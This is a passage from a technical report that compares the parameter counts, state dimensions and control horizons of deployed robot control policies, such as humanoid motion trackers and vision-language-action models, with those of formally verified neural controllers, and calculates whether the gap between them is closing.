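*Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is an early example. Its policy is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of recent observations and weights each one by its relevance to the next action. The policy was trained in simulation and then ran on a full-sized humanoid without further training.

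*Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction* (2024) describes a transformer policy with four layers of width 192 for Digit, a humanoid 1.6 metres tall. A transformer layer of width d has about 4d² parameters for relating observations to each other, and typically another 4d² to 8d² in a small feedforward network. The four layers therefore have between 1.2 and 1.8 million parameters, at least 20 times as many as ANYmal's policy.

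The next increase came with motion tracking. A tracking policy receives a reference motion, often recorded from a person, and moves the robot's joints to reproduce it. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained trackers with 1.2, 16 and 42 million parameters for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. In simulation, the smallest failed on 2.0% of unfamiliar motions and the largest on 0.4%. They used the largest on the real robot, where it completed 123 of 124 motions.

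Luo and colleagues say one limitation of their system is that it does not treat safety formally. One of its safeguards is a monitor that stops the policy if any joint moves too fast and then lets the joints give way gently.

*HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own tracker with three earlier ones and gives the size of each. For *Humanoid-GPT*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two of those earlier trackers, GMT and Any2Track, on a real G1, so both count as deployed. The table combines these sources, but the figures for Digit and for SONIC's stored parameters are estimates from the network layouts.

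| Policy | Year | Robot | Parameters used per step | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal walking policy | 2019 | ANYmal | 59,532 | 59,532 |
| Next-token policy | 2024 | Digit | 1.2–1.8 million | 1.2–1.8 million |
| GMT | 2025 | G1 | 2 million | 2 million |
| Any2Track | 2025 | G1 | 33 million | 33 million |
| SONIC | 2025 | G1 | 42 million | about 50 million |
| HoloMotion-1 | 2026 | G1 | 7 million | 400 million |
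| Humanoid-GPT, medium version | 2026 | G1 | 22.1 million | 22.1 million |

Qi and colleagues also trained a version with 80.4 million parameters. They measured only the versions with 5.7 and 22.1 million parameters on the real robot, so the largest does not count as deployed.

### Stored parameters and parameters in use

The last two columns differ because some policies use only part of their network at a time. SONIC has three encoders, for robot motions, human motions and a mixture of the two. Each turns a reference motion into a short numerical code, and a shared decoder turns the code into joint targets. Calculated from the published layer widths, the decoder has about 37 million parameters and an encoder about 4 million. The stated size of 42 million therefore matches the decoder plus the one encoder that runs at any moment.

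In HoloMotion-1, the difference is much larger. One of its layers contains 1,024 small networks called experts. At each control step, a router selects two of them, and one shared expert always runs. This lets the network store a great deal without slowing down. Chen and colleagues report that the policy could run 200 to 300 times per second on the robot's own computer, although the control loop needs only 50.

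Neither 7 nor 400 million is quite the right number for a proof. In most designs of this kind, two states in the same reachable set could lead to different experts, and a verification tool would have to follow each possibility. HoloMotion-1 avoids this because its router receives only the reference motion, so every starting state leads to the same sequence of experts for a fixed reference motion. Chen and colleagues chose this design after finding that the policy performed much worse on real hardware when the router also received the robot's measurements.

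If the experts hold nearly all of the 400 million parameters, each has roughly 390,000. The router can select at most 100 different experts over 50 control steps, or one second, and together these have about 39 million parameters. A proof about one second of a known dance would therefore involve a network about as large as SONIC. A proof for every possible reference motion would involve all 400 million.

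Parameter counts also understate how hard a transformer is to verify. HoloMotion-1 relates each new observation to as many as 31 earlier ones by multiplying quantities that all depend on the state. A verification tool has to bound these products as well as the nonlinear function at each neuron.

### Training data and further growth

Larger networks became useful as more recorded motion became available. According to Qi and colleagues, most earlier trackers learned from 6 to 9 million frames of motion, while SONIC used 100 million and Humanoid-GPT 2 billion. Humanoid-GPT's total includes copies of each motion at altered speeds, which made the dataset about five times as large. Without those copies, it would be about 400 million frames, still roughly four times SONIC's total.

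A larger network can do worse when trained on little data. When Qi and colleagues trained simple feedforward networks on 2 million frames, a small one tracked 76.9% of test motions without falling and a larger one 75.3%. With 2 billion frames, enlarging their transformer from 22.1 to 80.4 million parameters raised its score from 90.4% to 92.6%. On the real robot, the 22.1-million-parameter transformer followed joint positions more accurately than the 5.7-million-parameter one in three of four dances, and less accurately in the fourth.

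These gains are modest, and researchers disagree about their cause. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, argue that the number of recorded motions is a poor measure of training data. They think the amount of simulated practice matters just as much, and that recordings help mainly by making that practice more varied. They also replaced the usual feedforward network with a transformer, which they expected to benefit more from scale.

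The number of parameters used per step may not keep rising. In tests by Chen and colleagues, HoloMotion-1 completed 97.6% of motions using 7 million parameters per step, and SONIC completed 95.6% using 42 million. HoloMotion-1 also had a much smaller position error, but that comparison is less fair because the error measures where the robot is in the room, and Luo and colleagues trained SONIC to reproduce movements relative to the robot's own body. The two systems also learned from different data, so the result does not isolate the effect of network design. It does show that a policy can store more parameters while using fewer per step.

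### Layered systems

A tracker needs a reference motion, which can come from a recording, a person wearing motion sensors, or another neural network. Luo and colleagues tested the last option with GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, in tasks such as picking up a soda can and throwing it into a pedal bin.

Control passes through several layers that run at different speeds:

1. GR00T N1.5 outputs 78 numbers, of which 64 form a code for the motion of the whole body and 14 are finger joint angles.
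2. SONIC's decoder combines the code with the robot's recent measurements and outputs 29 joint targets, 50 times per second.
3. A separate program sends the latest targets to the motors 500 times per second.
4. A simple feedback law at each joint turns the difference between target and actual position into a torque.

By most accounts, GR00T N1.5 has about 3 billion parameters, roughly 80 times as many as the decoder below it. The large model chooses the movement, and the small one carries it out while keeping the robot upright. The combined system succeeded in an average of 75% of trials across five tasks. When Luo and colleagues had the large model output explicit body poses instead of codes on three tasks, success fell from 68% to 27%. The layers therefore cannot be exchanged freely, even if each works well alone.

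Which network to count depends on the specification. Both networks affect whether the can ends up in the bin, so a proof of that would have to cover both. A proof that the robot stays upright could, in principle, cover the fast controller alone, if it allowed for every command the large model might send. But each command is a code of 64 numbers with 32 possible levels each, so there are 32⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, possible commands. Some of them probably describe movements that no robot could make without falling. A useful proof would need a smaller set of permitted commands and a mechanism that rejects all others.

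Counting the network that outputs the joint targets in the humanoid class, and the large model in its own class, keeps the growth series most consistent. ANYmal fits this rule because a planning program or a person with a joystick already supplied its commands in 2019. Adding the large model to SONIC's size would create a jump of nearly two orders of magnitude, even though the network that balances the robot had not changed.

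### Vision-language-action models

Parameter counts for this class are widely quoted, rounded figures, so growth rates calculated from them are only rough. Google's RT-1 had about 35 million parameters in 2022, and its successor RT-2 had up to 55 billion in 2023. RT-2 was so much larger because it started from an existing model for images and text, which was then trained further to output robot actions.

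Many later models are smaller than the largest version of RT-2. OpenVLA and π0, both from 2024, have about 7 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. Speed is one likely reason, since the largest RT-2 ran on remote servers and could act only one to three times per second.

The record size cannot fall, so its growth rate from 2022 to 2026 is at least ln(55 billion / 35 million) / 4, or 1.8 per year, and higher if anyone has deployed a model with more than 55 billion parameters. But all of that growth happened within a year. If the typical model had about 3 billion parameters in 2025, typical size grew at about 1.5 per year from 2022, again mostly through the single step from purpose-built networks to models pretrained on images and text.

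Some of these models include their own fast network. Helix, introduced in 2025 by the robotics company Figure, combines a model of about 7 billion parameters with a second network of about 80 million that acts 200 times per second. The second network is larger than SONIC, but it also processes camera images, so it does not belong in the same series as controllers that receive only joint and body measurements.

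### Inputs, state variables and run length

The number of inputs has risen along with network size, from 97 for ANYmal to about 1,500 for SONIC, but the input count is a poor guide to the difficulty of a proof. For example, the controller in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026), which also runs on a G1 at 50 steps per second, has 536 inputs. It receives 67 numbers about the robot's body, the 29 values of its previous action and 440 numbers that describe the next ten frames of the reference motion. For a known motion, 350 of those 440 are fixed in advance because they describe the motion itself and not the robot's position relative to it. Only the remaining 186 inputs depend on what the robot has done.

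State dimension follows from the robot's mechanics. A free-moving body has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and each joint adds one. Every degree of freedom needs a position and a velocity:

- ANYmal has 2 × (6 + 12) = 36 state variables.
- The G1 has 2 × (6 + 29) = 70.
- Digit has 72, since *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) gives it 36 degrees of freedom including those of the body.

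The largest number in this series has therefore doubled since 2019, a growth rate of 0.10 per year. The count excludes the motors' internal states, the shape of the ground and any object the robot carries.

A policy with memory adds variables. SONIC receives the last ten sets of body measurements and actions. Predicting its next output in a proof requires tracking nine earlier sets of 64 measurements and ten earlier sets of 29 actions, or 866 numbers in addition to the 70 that describe the robot. ANYmal's policy uses joint states from two and four steps earlier, which adds about 108 numbers to the 36 that describe the robot. By this count, the state of the whole loop grew from about 144 to 936 variables, or by 0.27 per year. Most of the added variables are copies of earlier values, which are easier to handle than new physical quantities, but a tool that tracks only the robot's current state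 cannot analyse these policies exactly.

Control rates have fallen from 200 steps per second on ANYmal to 50 on the G1, more because the robot and task changed than because similar machines are getting slower. At a lower rate, a proof has fewer steps to cover in the same length of time, but current proofs still fall far short of the durations that matter in practice. Hwangbo and colleagues tested ANYmal for five minutes, or 60,000 control steps, without a failure. The longest finite horizon in the competition's proofs is 50 steps, which would cover a quarter of a second of that test, or one second on a G1.

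Outdoor tests run longer. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* reports that Digit walked more than 4 miles of hiking trails in Berkeley. At an assumed 1 metre per second and 50 control steps per second, that distance would take almost two hours and about 320,000 steps. These numbers are not a meaningful measure of growth, because developers choose how long to run a test.

### Missing data

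Commercial developers have less reason than university laboratories to publish network sizes, which was already a problem at the start of the series. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues named SpotMini, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, as a capable machine whose details the company had not disclosed.

Unpublished policies distort the measured growth rate only if their size relative to published ones changes over time. If the largest unpublished policy was no larger than the largest published one in 2019 but is ten times as large in 2026, the measured rate is too low by ln 10 / 7, or 0.33 per year. If the same change took place over two years, the rate for that period would be too low by 1.15 per year.

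Published sizes are also biased toward large networks, because developers who have scaled up a network report its size as part of their result, while those who use a standard small network may not mention it. Luo and colleagues note that leading humanoid policies are often still small, such as three-layer feedforward networks. The three-layer network that Qi and colleagues used for comparison had 0.25 million parameters. If most humanoids run something similar, the typical policy is about a hundred times smaller than the trackers in the table.

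### Yearly growth rates

The next table gives the growth rates. For humanoids, "typical" means the median number of parameters used per step across the five trackers from 2025 and 2026. This rate is probably too high because of the bias in published sizes. The rows for legged robots combine ANYmal with the humanoids to cover the same seven years as the verified series.

| Class and measure | Period | First value | Last value | Growth per year |
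|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast loops, neurons, upper end of common practice | 2019–2026 | 384 | 1,024 | 0.14 |
| Fast loops, parameters, upper end of common practice | 2019–2026 | 59,532 | 318,988 | 0.24 |
| Humanoids, largest, parameters per step | 2024–2026 | 1.2–1.8 million | 42 million | 1.6–1.8 |
| Humanoids, largest, parameters stored | 2024–2026 | 1.2–1.8 million | 400 million | 2.7–2.9 |
| Humanoids, typical, parameters per step | 2024–2026 | 1.2–1.8 million | 22.1 million | 1.3–1.5 |
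| Vision-language-action, largest | 2022–2026 | 35 million | at least 55 billion | at least 1.8 |
| Vision-language-action, typical | 2022–2025 | 35 million | about 3 billion | about 1.5 |
| Legged robots, neurons in feedforward networks | 2019–2026 | 384 | 19,456 | 0.56 |
| Legged robots, parameters per step | 2019–2026 | 59,532 | 42 million | 0.94 |
| Legged robots, parameters stored | 2019–2026 | 59,532 | 400 million | 1.26 |
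| Legged robots, state variables | 2019–2026 | 36 | 72 | 0.10 |
| Legged robots, control steps per second | 2019–2026 | 200 | 50 | −0.20 |

The neuron count for SONIC is the sum of the hidden neurons in one encoder (4,096) and in the decoder (15,360). Transformers have no equally clear neuron count, because they apply the same weights to every observation in the sequence.

The humanoid rates are based on only two years and a single starting policy. If a more representative policy from 2024 had twice as many parameters, each rate would fall by ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35, but would still be well above zero. The seven-year rates for legged robots are less sensitive to the choice of starting policy, but they average over a period in which growth sped up. Parameters used per step grew by 0.6 to 0.7 per year from ANYmal to the 2024 policy for Digit, and by 1.6 to 1.8 per year after that.

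ANYmal's network is also a low starting point for robots in general, because robot hands and camera-guided arms already used larger networks in 2019. A record covering all kinds of robots would start higher and, if it ended at the same value, show slower growth.

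## Smaller controllers, verified safety layers and statistical guarantees

The gap can also shrink if engineers make the controller smaller, prove only part of the system or accept a weaker guarantee. Some of these choices change the size of the deployed or verified network, while others change what "verified" means.

### Policies small enough for a microcontroller

In October 2026, Cao and colleagues tested how small a useful policy can be. Their networks have two layers of equal width, from 2 to 32 neurons each. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables and four rotor thrusts, the networks have 44 to 1,604 parameters.

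Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely found a safe policy in such small networks, so the training program uses an evolution strategy. It shifts all parameters in a random direction and in the opposite one, simulates both versions, and moves the parameters towards the better one. After many such steps, it tests the policy on new starting states and disturbances. If any test fails, the program adds the failing scenarios to the training set and resumes training. Passing gives a statistical guarantee that, with 99% confidence, the policy breaks a safety limit or misses its stated performance in at most 1% of such scenarios. The program then widens the range of starting states and repeats the process.

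The method found a passing cart-pole policy at every network size. The quadrotor needed at least 8 neurons per layer at 50 control steps per second, and 4 per layer at 100. Reinforcement learning with safety penalties found no passing quadrotor policy at any size. But it took only about three hours on one processor core, while the evolution strategy used up to 1,000 cores and could take more than ten hours for the quadrotor.

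Cao and colleagues then ran the best-scoring policies on real machines without further training. One steadied a cart-pole that started 28 centimetres from its target, and another flew a quadrotor through a series of waypoints. On a separate microcontroller, the policies needed at most 7.5 kilobytes of memory and 2.6% of the time available per control step.

The experiments do not show how much performance a small network loses compared with a conventional one, because the reinforcement-learning policies were equally small. Among the sizes tested, larger networks were no better. On the quadrotor, they tended to pass for a smaller range of starting states, because the evolution strategy works less well with many parameters.

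Micro policies make the controllers deployed on these machines smaller, but they do not increase the size of controllers that have been verified, because their guarantee is statistical. Network size alone should not prevent a full proof, since CORA verified the competition's quadrotor controller, which has 192 neurons, three times as many as the largest micro policy. The control rate may be a bigger obstacle, because at 50 steps per second the competition's longest horizon would cover only one second of flight.

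### Training with the verifier in the loop

Developers can also train a controller so that a verification tool loses little accuracy on it, as they did for the robust navigation controller. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute reachable sets throughout training. A fast method encloses the states at each control step in a box, and the training objective penalises:

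- the distance from the centre of the box to the goal
- overlap between the box and an obstacle
- the volume of the box
- changes in the box late in the run, so that the system settles

They tested this on a simulated car with three state variables and a network of 64 neurons. The boxes reached the goal in 24 steps without touching either obstacle. In another test, two controllers drove almost identically, but the one with the larger volume penalty had much tighter boxes. In a third test, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22, which proves that the car never leaves that region.

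Their largest example has 96 neurons and six state variables, so it isn't a record for size. It is called a quadrotor, but its equations leave out tilting and let the network set the acceleration in each direction. The penalties make the controller more likely to meet the specification but don't guarantee it, so the finished controller still needs a proof.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* applies similar training to both controllers and learned models of the plant. In tests on 1,000 random initial sets, the training made the reachable sets much tighter with a slight loss of accuracy. The experiments include a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, but the computed sets hold for a learned model of the block's motion, which may differ from the real motion.

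The same tool took 0.2 seconds to compute reachable sets over 100 steps for six coupled quadrotors, which have 72 state variables in total. As with the vehicle platoon, this tests how well the computation scales and does not prove that the system meets a specification.

This kind of training could allow larger controllers to be verified, but only if developers train them this way. Neither study reports the performance loss as a percentage.

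### Controllers made of lookup tables

Another option is to replace the usual network with a structure that a tool can analyse exactly. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) builds controllers from lookup tables. The controller compares each sensor reading with 63 thresholds and stores a 1 for each threshold the reading has reached and a 0 for each of the others. These bits feed two layers of 1,024 tables. Each table takes six bits and outputs one. For each motor, the controller counts the ones in a group of the second layer's outputs and looks up the action for that count. Standard reinforcement learning can train the tables and their connections.

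The thresholds divide the state space into boxes, and the action is the same everywhere within a box. A verification tool can therefore split the reachable set along the box boundaries and look up the exact action for each piece. It only needs to approximate the plant and has no undecided neurons to handle.

The table compares these controllers with conventional networks by total reward per simulated run. The first five tasks are standard MuJoCo walking and running tests, and their figures are medians over ten trained controllers. The docking figures are averages from later work on three controllers.

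| Task | Conventional network | Lookup tables | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 | +2% |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 | −35% |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 | +11% |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 | −2% |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% |
| Docking, after repair | 3.096 | 2.994–3.066 | −1% to −3% |

Only the docking controllers come with a proof. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, obtained it with ReachECO, a method from November 2026 for repairing controllers that fail verification. It works in five steps:

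1. Compute reachable sets forwards until one is about to enter the unsafe region, or a region from which a violation is unavoidable.
2. Search for a different action that avoids this.
3. If there is none, go back one control step and search for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
4. Choose one action for each affected box so that all the safe sequences found remain possible, and keep the actions close to the original ones.
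5. Verify the changed controller again from the earliest affected step.

Going back is necessary because a car close to an obstacle may already be moving too fast to stop. The repair adds a small circuit that corrects the output in the affected boxes and leaves it unchanged everywhere else.

Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers for a simple cruise control problem with two state variables. Before the repair, between 12% and 33% of sampled runs ended in a collision. Afterwards, all five were provably safe for an unlimited time, and their average reward rose by 59% because collisions carry a large penalty. Making these controllers provably safe did not reduce their performance, but the original controllers were poor.

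The docking result is more striking because no tool in the 2025 competition could verify the 40-step docking problem on its full initial set. Kresse and colleagues used a larger initial set and proved that their spacecraft obeys the speed limit until it docks, which takes more than 850 control steps. The proofs and repairs took 15 to 65 minutes per controller. One controller needed no repairs, another needed them in 5 of about 689 million boxes, and a third needed them in 3,309.

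This counts as a verified system, although it does not verify the competition's own network. Its horizon is 17 times the competition's longest, but the plant is linear and has only four state variables. Its 2,048 lookup tables are not comparable with the record of 500 neurons, because the tool evaluates the tables exactly and does not need to bound them.

The difficulty is now the number of boxes rather than the network. This number grows exponentially with the state dimension, as in any grid. ReachECO examines only the boxes the system might reach, but Kresse and colleagues still name higher-dimensional plants as the main challenge. They report no tests on physical machines.

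### A verified controller beneath a large planner

In September 2025, Nath and colleagues instead left the large network, a generative planner, unverified. The planner proposes a path, for example from a camera image and a written instruction, and a small tracking controller steers the robot along it. The controller's inputs are the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points of the path. Two layers of eight neurons are enough for most of their tests.

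The proof treats the path as fixed. The tool combines 100 steps of the plant and tracking controller into one function and computes a box that bounds the state at each step, for all starting states in a small region and all disturbances up to a given size. If the boxes avoid every obstacle and the last one lies inside the goal region, the path goes into a library. When the robot runs, the planner proposes a new path, but the robot follows the most similar one in the library.

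The planner can therefore have any number of parameters without making the proof harder. Nath and colleagues verified a path for a quadcopter with 12 state variables in 36 minutes. The proof uses a discrete-time model of the quadcopter and covers five seconds of flight around a spherical obstacle.

They also measured how often plans were safe without the library:

| Planner and machine | Plan executed directly | With tracking controller | With verified library |
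|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion planner, planar quadcopter | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Flow-matching planner, planar quadcopter | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Vision-language model, wheeled robot model | – | 16% | 100% |

The first two columns of percentages come from 50 to 126 sampled plans per planner, and the last column gives a result proved for the chosen starting region. On a real wheeled robot, the tracking controller followed plans from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the robot stayed within the computed sets.

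The proof does not cover whether the planner interpreted the instruction correctly or chose a sensible destination, and it assumes that the obstacle positions are correct. If the planner proposes an unusual path, the nearest one in the library may be a poor substitute. The difference between the proposed and executed paths shrank as the library grew, but Nath and colleagues do not report how much the substitution reduces task performance.

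This approach changes which network counts as the deployed controller. For collision avoidance around known obstacles, that network has 16 neurons instead of a planner's millions of parameters. The approach does not increase the verified network size. Larger tracking controllers followed paths more accurately in these tests, but their computed sets were wider, which would make the proof harder.

### Failure probabilities from sampled runs

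Statistical verification uses simulated runs to estimate how often a policy fails. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of all scenarios. The probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ ln 20 / N ≈ 3 / N.

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, 300 successes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%. For the 1% bound with 99% confidence that Cao and colleagues used, 459 successful runs are enough.

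The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, so the method works for any system that can be simulated often enough. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) applies it to a simulated humanoid, which no closed-loop proof covers. The guarantee includes a total reward of at least 12,240 per run in all but a small permitted fraction of scenarios.

The main weakness of statistical guarantees is that they can miss rare failures. In a test by Nath and colleagues, a drone hit an obstacle in only seven of a million simulated runs. A check with 459 runs would pass this controller 99.7% of the time, and the resulting claim that it fails in at most 1% of runs would be correct. A safety proof would fail because the computed reachable set touches the obstacle. One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers, which steers a car around obstacles, had no failures in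 1,000 runs, giving an upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate, but reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO removed this violation by changing 39 boxes, although it may have existed only in the overapproximation.

The bound also depends on how the test samples scenarios. Suppose a drone fails whenever it starts in one corner that makes up 0.5% of its starting region. If the test samples the region evenly, a 1% bound on the failure rate is correct. But if the drone's owner launches 10% of flights from that corner, the failure rate is 10%.

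Differences between the simulator and the real machine can have the same effect. Cao and colleagues also tested a second type of policy, which adds a small network's output to that of a conventional linear controller. For the quadrotor, this type passed the statistical check at all five network sizes, more often than the plain networks did. It also performed better than the plain network in a simulator closer to the real machine. But on the real quadrotor it crashed at both control rates. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which relied on an inaccurate model of the drone.

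Other hardware results are more encouraging. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) compared neural policies with a linear controller whose mathematical certificate was based on a simplified model. The neural policies passed the statistical check on regions 6.14 times as large as the linear controller's for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The cart-pole region has four dimensions and the quadrotor region has twelve, so both were only about 1.57 times as wide per dimension on average. When a large fan blew on the real quadrotor, the linear controller failed and the neural policies completed the course.

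Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee, because the 99% confidence applies to one check and these training methods may run many. If an engineer tests 50 policies that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes by luck is almost 40%. Setting a stricter confidence level for each check solves this problem and needs only moderately more runs. The stricter level is necessary even if each check uses new scenarios.

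Statistical verification changes the meaning of "verified" without changing the size of either the verified or the deployed controllers. Counting its results would make the gap look much smaller for humanoids, but they do not meet the condition that the method be sound.

### Whether the part that decides safety is small

A critic could object that these approaches avoid the scaling problem. None of them proves anything about a humanoid policy with 42 million parameters, and a tracking controller with 16 neurons is far smaller than the networks tools could verify in 2019.

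The reply is that a deployed system needs a guarantee only for the part that determines whether it is safe, and this part may be small. This is convincing for the wheeled robot, because the tracking controller always sets the final motor commands and can follow a verified path whatever the planner proposes. Making the planner ten times larger would therefore not weaken the proof.

The case for a verified safety layer is less convincing for a walking humanoid, because in layered systems such as SONIC the large tracking network itself keeps the robot upright. A simple monitor can switch off the motors, but then the robot may fall. A smaller verified controller would have to keep the robot balanced from any state in which it might take over, and nobody has demonstrated one. Some specifications, such as never handing a person the wrong medicine, also depend on the planner.

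## The gap calculated under each measure

In 2019, the walking policy on ANYmal, the first robot in the deployed series and a four-legged one, had slightly fewer parameters than the largest verified network. By 2026, the largest humanoid policy used about 680 times as many parameters per control step as that verified network. Over the same seven years, the number of state variables doubled for both verified and deployed controllers. Whether the gap is closing therefore depends on the measure and the kind of robot.

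### Ratios in 2019, 2022 and 2026

Each cell gives deployed size divided by verified size. The verified values are the competition's records under the five conditions. Developers choose how long a robot runs, so the horizon comparison assumes one minute of operation.

| Measure | Class | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Fast loops | 384 / 500 = 0.77 | no new figure | 1,024 / 500 = 2.0 |
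| | Humanoids | – | – | 19,456 / 500 = 39 |
| Parameters | Fast loops | 59,532 / 61,601 = 0.97 | no new figure | 318,988 / 61,601 = 5.2 |
| | Humanoids | – | – | 42 million / 61,601 = 680 |
| | Vision-language-action | – | 35 million / 61,601 = 570 | 55 billion / 61,601 = 890,000 |
| State variables | Fast loops | 36 / 6 = 6 | 36 / 12 = 3 | 36 / 12 = 3 |
| | Humanoids | – | – | 72 / 12 = 6 |
| Controller inputs | Fast loops | 97 / 5 = 19 | no new figure | no new figure |
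| | Humanoids | – | – | 1,500 / 12 = 125 |
| Control steps in one minute | Fast loops | 12,000 / 50 = 240 | 600,000 / 50 = 12,000 | 600,000 / 50 = 12,000 |
| | Humanoids | – | – | 3,000 / 50 = 60 |
| | Vision-language-action | – | – | 60–180 / 50 = 1.2–3.6 |

The data for 2022 are sparse. They include Google's RT-1 and the fusion reactor controller, but no new network size for fast control loops. The figure of 36 state variables assumes that a four-legged robot with 12 joints is still the most complex machine in that class.

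The table has no rows for the neurons, state variables or inputs of vision-language-action models. These models are transformers, which have no clear neuron count. The state of the system they control includes every object the robot might touch. Their inputs are mostly pixels, and the number of pixels is a poor guide to difficulty.

### Closing rates

An error of a factor of two in the first or last value of a series shifts its closing rate by 0.10 if the series spans seven years, 0.17 if it spans four and 0.35 if it spans two. The table labels a series "stable" if an error of that size could account for its whole closing rate. The rows for legged robots again combine ANYmal with the humanoids.

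| Series | Period | Verified growth | Deployed growth | Closing rate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast loops, neurons | 2019–2026 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.14 | widening |
| Fast loops, parameters | 2019–2026 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 | widening |
| Fast loops, state variables | 2019–2026 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | stable |
| Humanoids, parameters per step | 2024–2026 | 0 | 1.6–1.8 | −1.6 to −1.8 | widening |
| Vision-language-action, parameters | 2022–2026 | 0 | at least 1.8 | −1.8 or lower | widening |
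| Legged robots, neurons | 2019–2026 | 0 | 0.56 | −0.56 | widening |
| Legged robots, parameters per step | 2019–2026 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.94 | widening |
| Legged robots, state variables | 2019–2026 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | stable |
| Legged robots, controller inputs | 2019–2026 | 0.13 | 0.39 | −0.27 | widening |
| Legged robots, control steps | 2019–2026 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 | narrowing |

The data are too sparse to calculate any other rate. For humanoids alone, only the parameter counts cover more than one year in enough detail. For fast loops, the jump in control steps comes from comparing a walking robot with a fusion reactor, so it isn't a trend.

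Measured by parameters, the gap is widening in every class. It doubles about every three years for fast loops and every nine months for legged robots. The gap narrows only in the control-step series, because humanoids have a lower control rate, not because proofs have become longer.

The gap in state variables is also less stable than it looks, because the growth on each side comes from a single change. For verifiable controllers, that change was the quadrotor in 2022, and for deployed controllers, it was the switch from a four-legged robot to humanoids.

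### How much the rates depend on choices

| Choice | Series | Original rate | New rate | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count FABRIC's network with 1,000 neurons | Fast loops, neurons | −0.14 | −0.04 | stable |
| Count FABRIC's network with 81,601 parameters | Fast loops, parameters | −0.24 | −0.20 | widening |
| Count the platoon with 200 state variables | Legged robots, state variables | 0.00 | +0.40 | narrowing |
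| Count the docking proof with 850 steps | Legged robots, control steps | +0.20 | +0.60 | narrowing |
| Use typical policies | Humanoids, parameters | −1.6 to −1.8 | −1.3 to −1.5 | widening |
| Start in 2020, using each year's own proofs | Fast loops, parameters | −0.24 | +0.27 | narrowing |
| Start in 2022 | Legged robots, state variables | 0.00 | −0.17 | stable |
| Start in 2023 | Vision-language-action, parameters | −1.8 or lower | about 0 | stable |
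| Count the policy's memory as state | Legged robots, state variables | 0.00 | −0.17 | widening |

Research outside the competition matters most for state variables. The vehicle platoon had 200 of them, but nobody proved that it met a specification. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) comes closer because it verifies certificates for vehicle platoons, drone formations and small power grids. It saves work because many nodes in such a network are equivalent. When a new group of vehicles joined an existing platoon, reusing the old controllers and certificates cut verification from 236 seconds to 61. This is progress for fleets of similar machines, but not for a single robot whose joints all act on one body.

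The docking proof by Kresse and colleagues does meet the five conditions, so the rate of +0.60 is legitimate for horizons alone.

Measuring typical policies instead of the largest ones does not change the labels for humanoids and vision-language-action models, but it can make the gap much smaller. If most humanoids run a feedforward network with about 0.25 million parameters, the 2026 ratio is 4 instead of 680. Typical networks for fast loops may not have grown, in which case that gap is stable.

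The choice of start year can reverse the sign of the trend. Measured from the low 2020 value of 961 parameters, the size of verified controllers appears to grow by 0.51 per year, but that growth only made up for the drop since 2019. For vision-language-action models, the published figures show no widening of the gap since RT-2 in 2023, though an undisclosed larger model could change that.

### All measures at once

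Comparing records one at a time makes verification look more capable than it is, because the records come from different systems. Benchmark-7 has the most parameters, but its plant has only three state variables, while the quadrotor has 12 state variables and a controller with only 9,347 parameters.

A stricter test compares a deployed policy with each verified system by neurons, parameters and state variables, and keeps the largest of the three ratios. The joint gap is the smallest of these ratios across all verified systems.

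For ANYmal in 2019, the closest system was TORA, the cart on a spring. The ratios were 1.3 for neurons, 2.9 for parameters and 9 for state variables, so the joint gap was 9. For a large fast-loop network on the same robot in 2026, the closest system was Benchmark-7, with ratios of 2.0, 5.2 and 12. The joint gap went from 9 to 12, a closing rate of −0.04, which counts as stable. In this class, the plant's state variables determine the gap, and growth in the network has hardly affected it so far.

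For the humanoid policy SONIC, the closest system is again Benchmark-7, but the ratios are 39, 680 and 23. The joint gap for legged robots grew from 9 to 680, a rate of −0.62. It grew more slowly than the gap for parameters alone because the plant was already the larger problem in 2019.

Some deployed policies are small enough to match a verified system closely. For example, the competition's quadrotor is a natural counterpart to the quadrotor policies that Cao and colleagues flew in 2026.

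| Measure | Deployed micro policy | Verified competition quadrotor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | at most 64 | 192 | at most 0.33 |
| Parameters | at most 1,604 | 9,347 | at most 0.17 |
| State variables | 12 | 12 | 1 |
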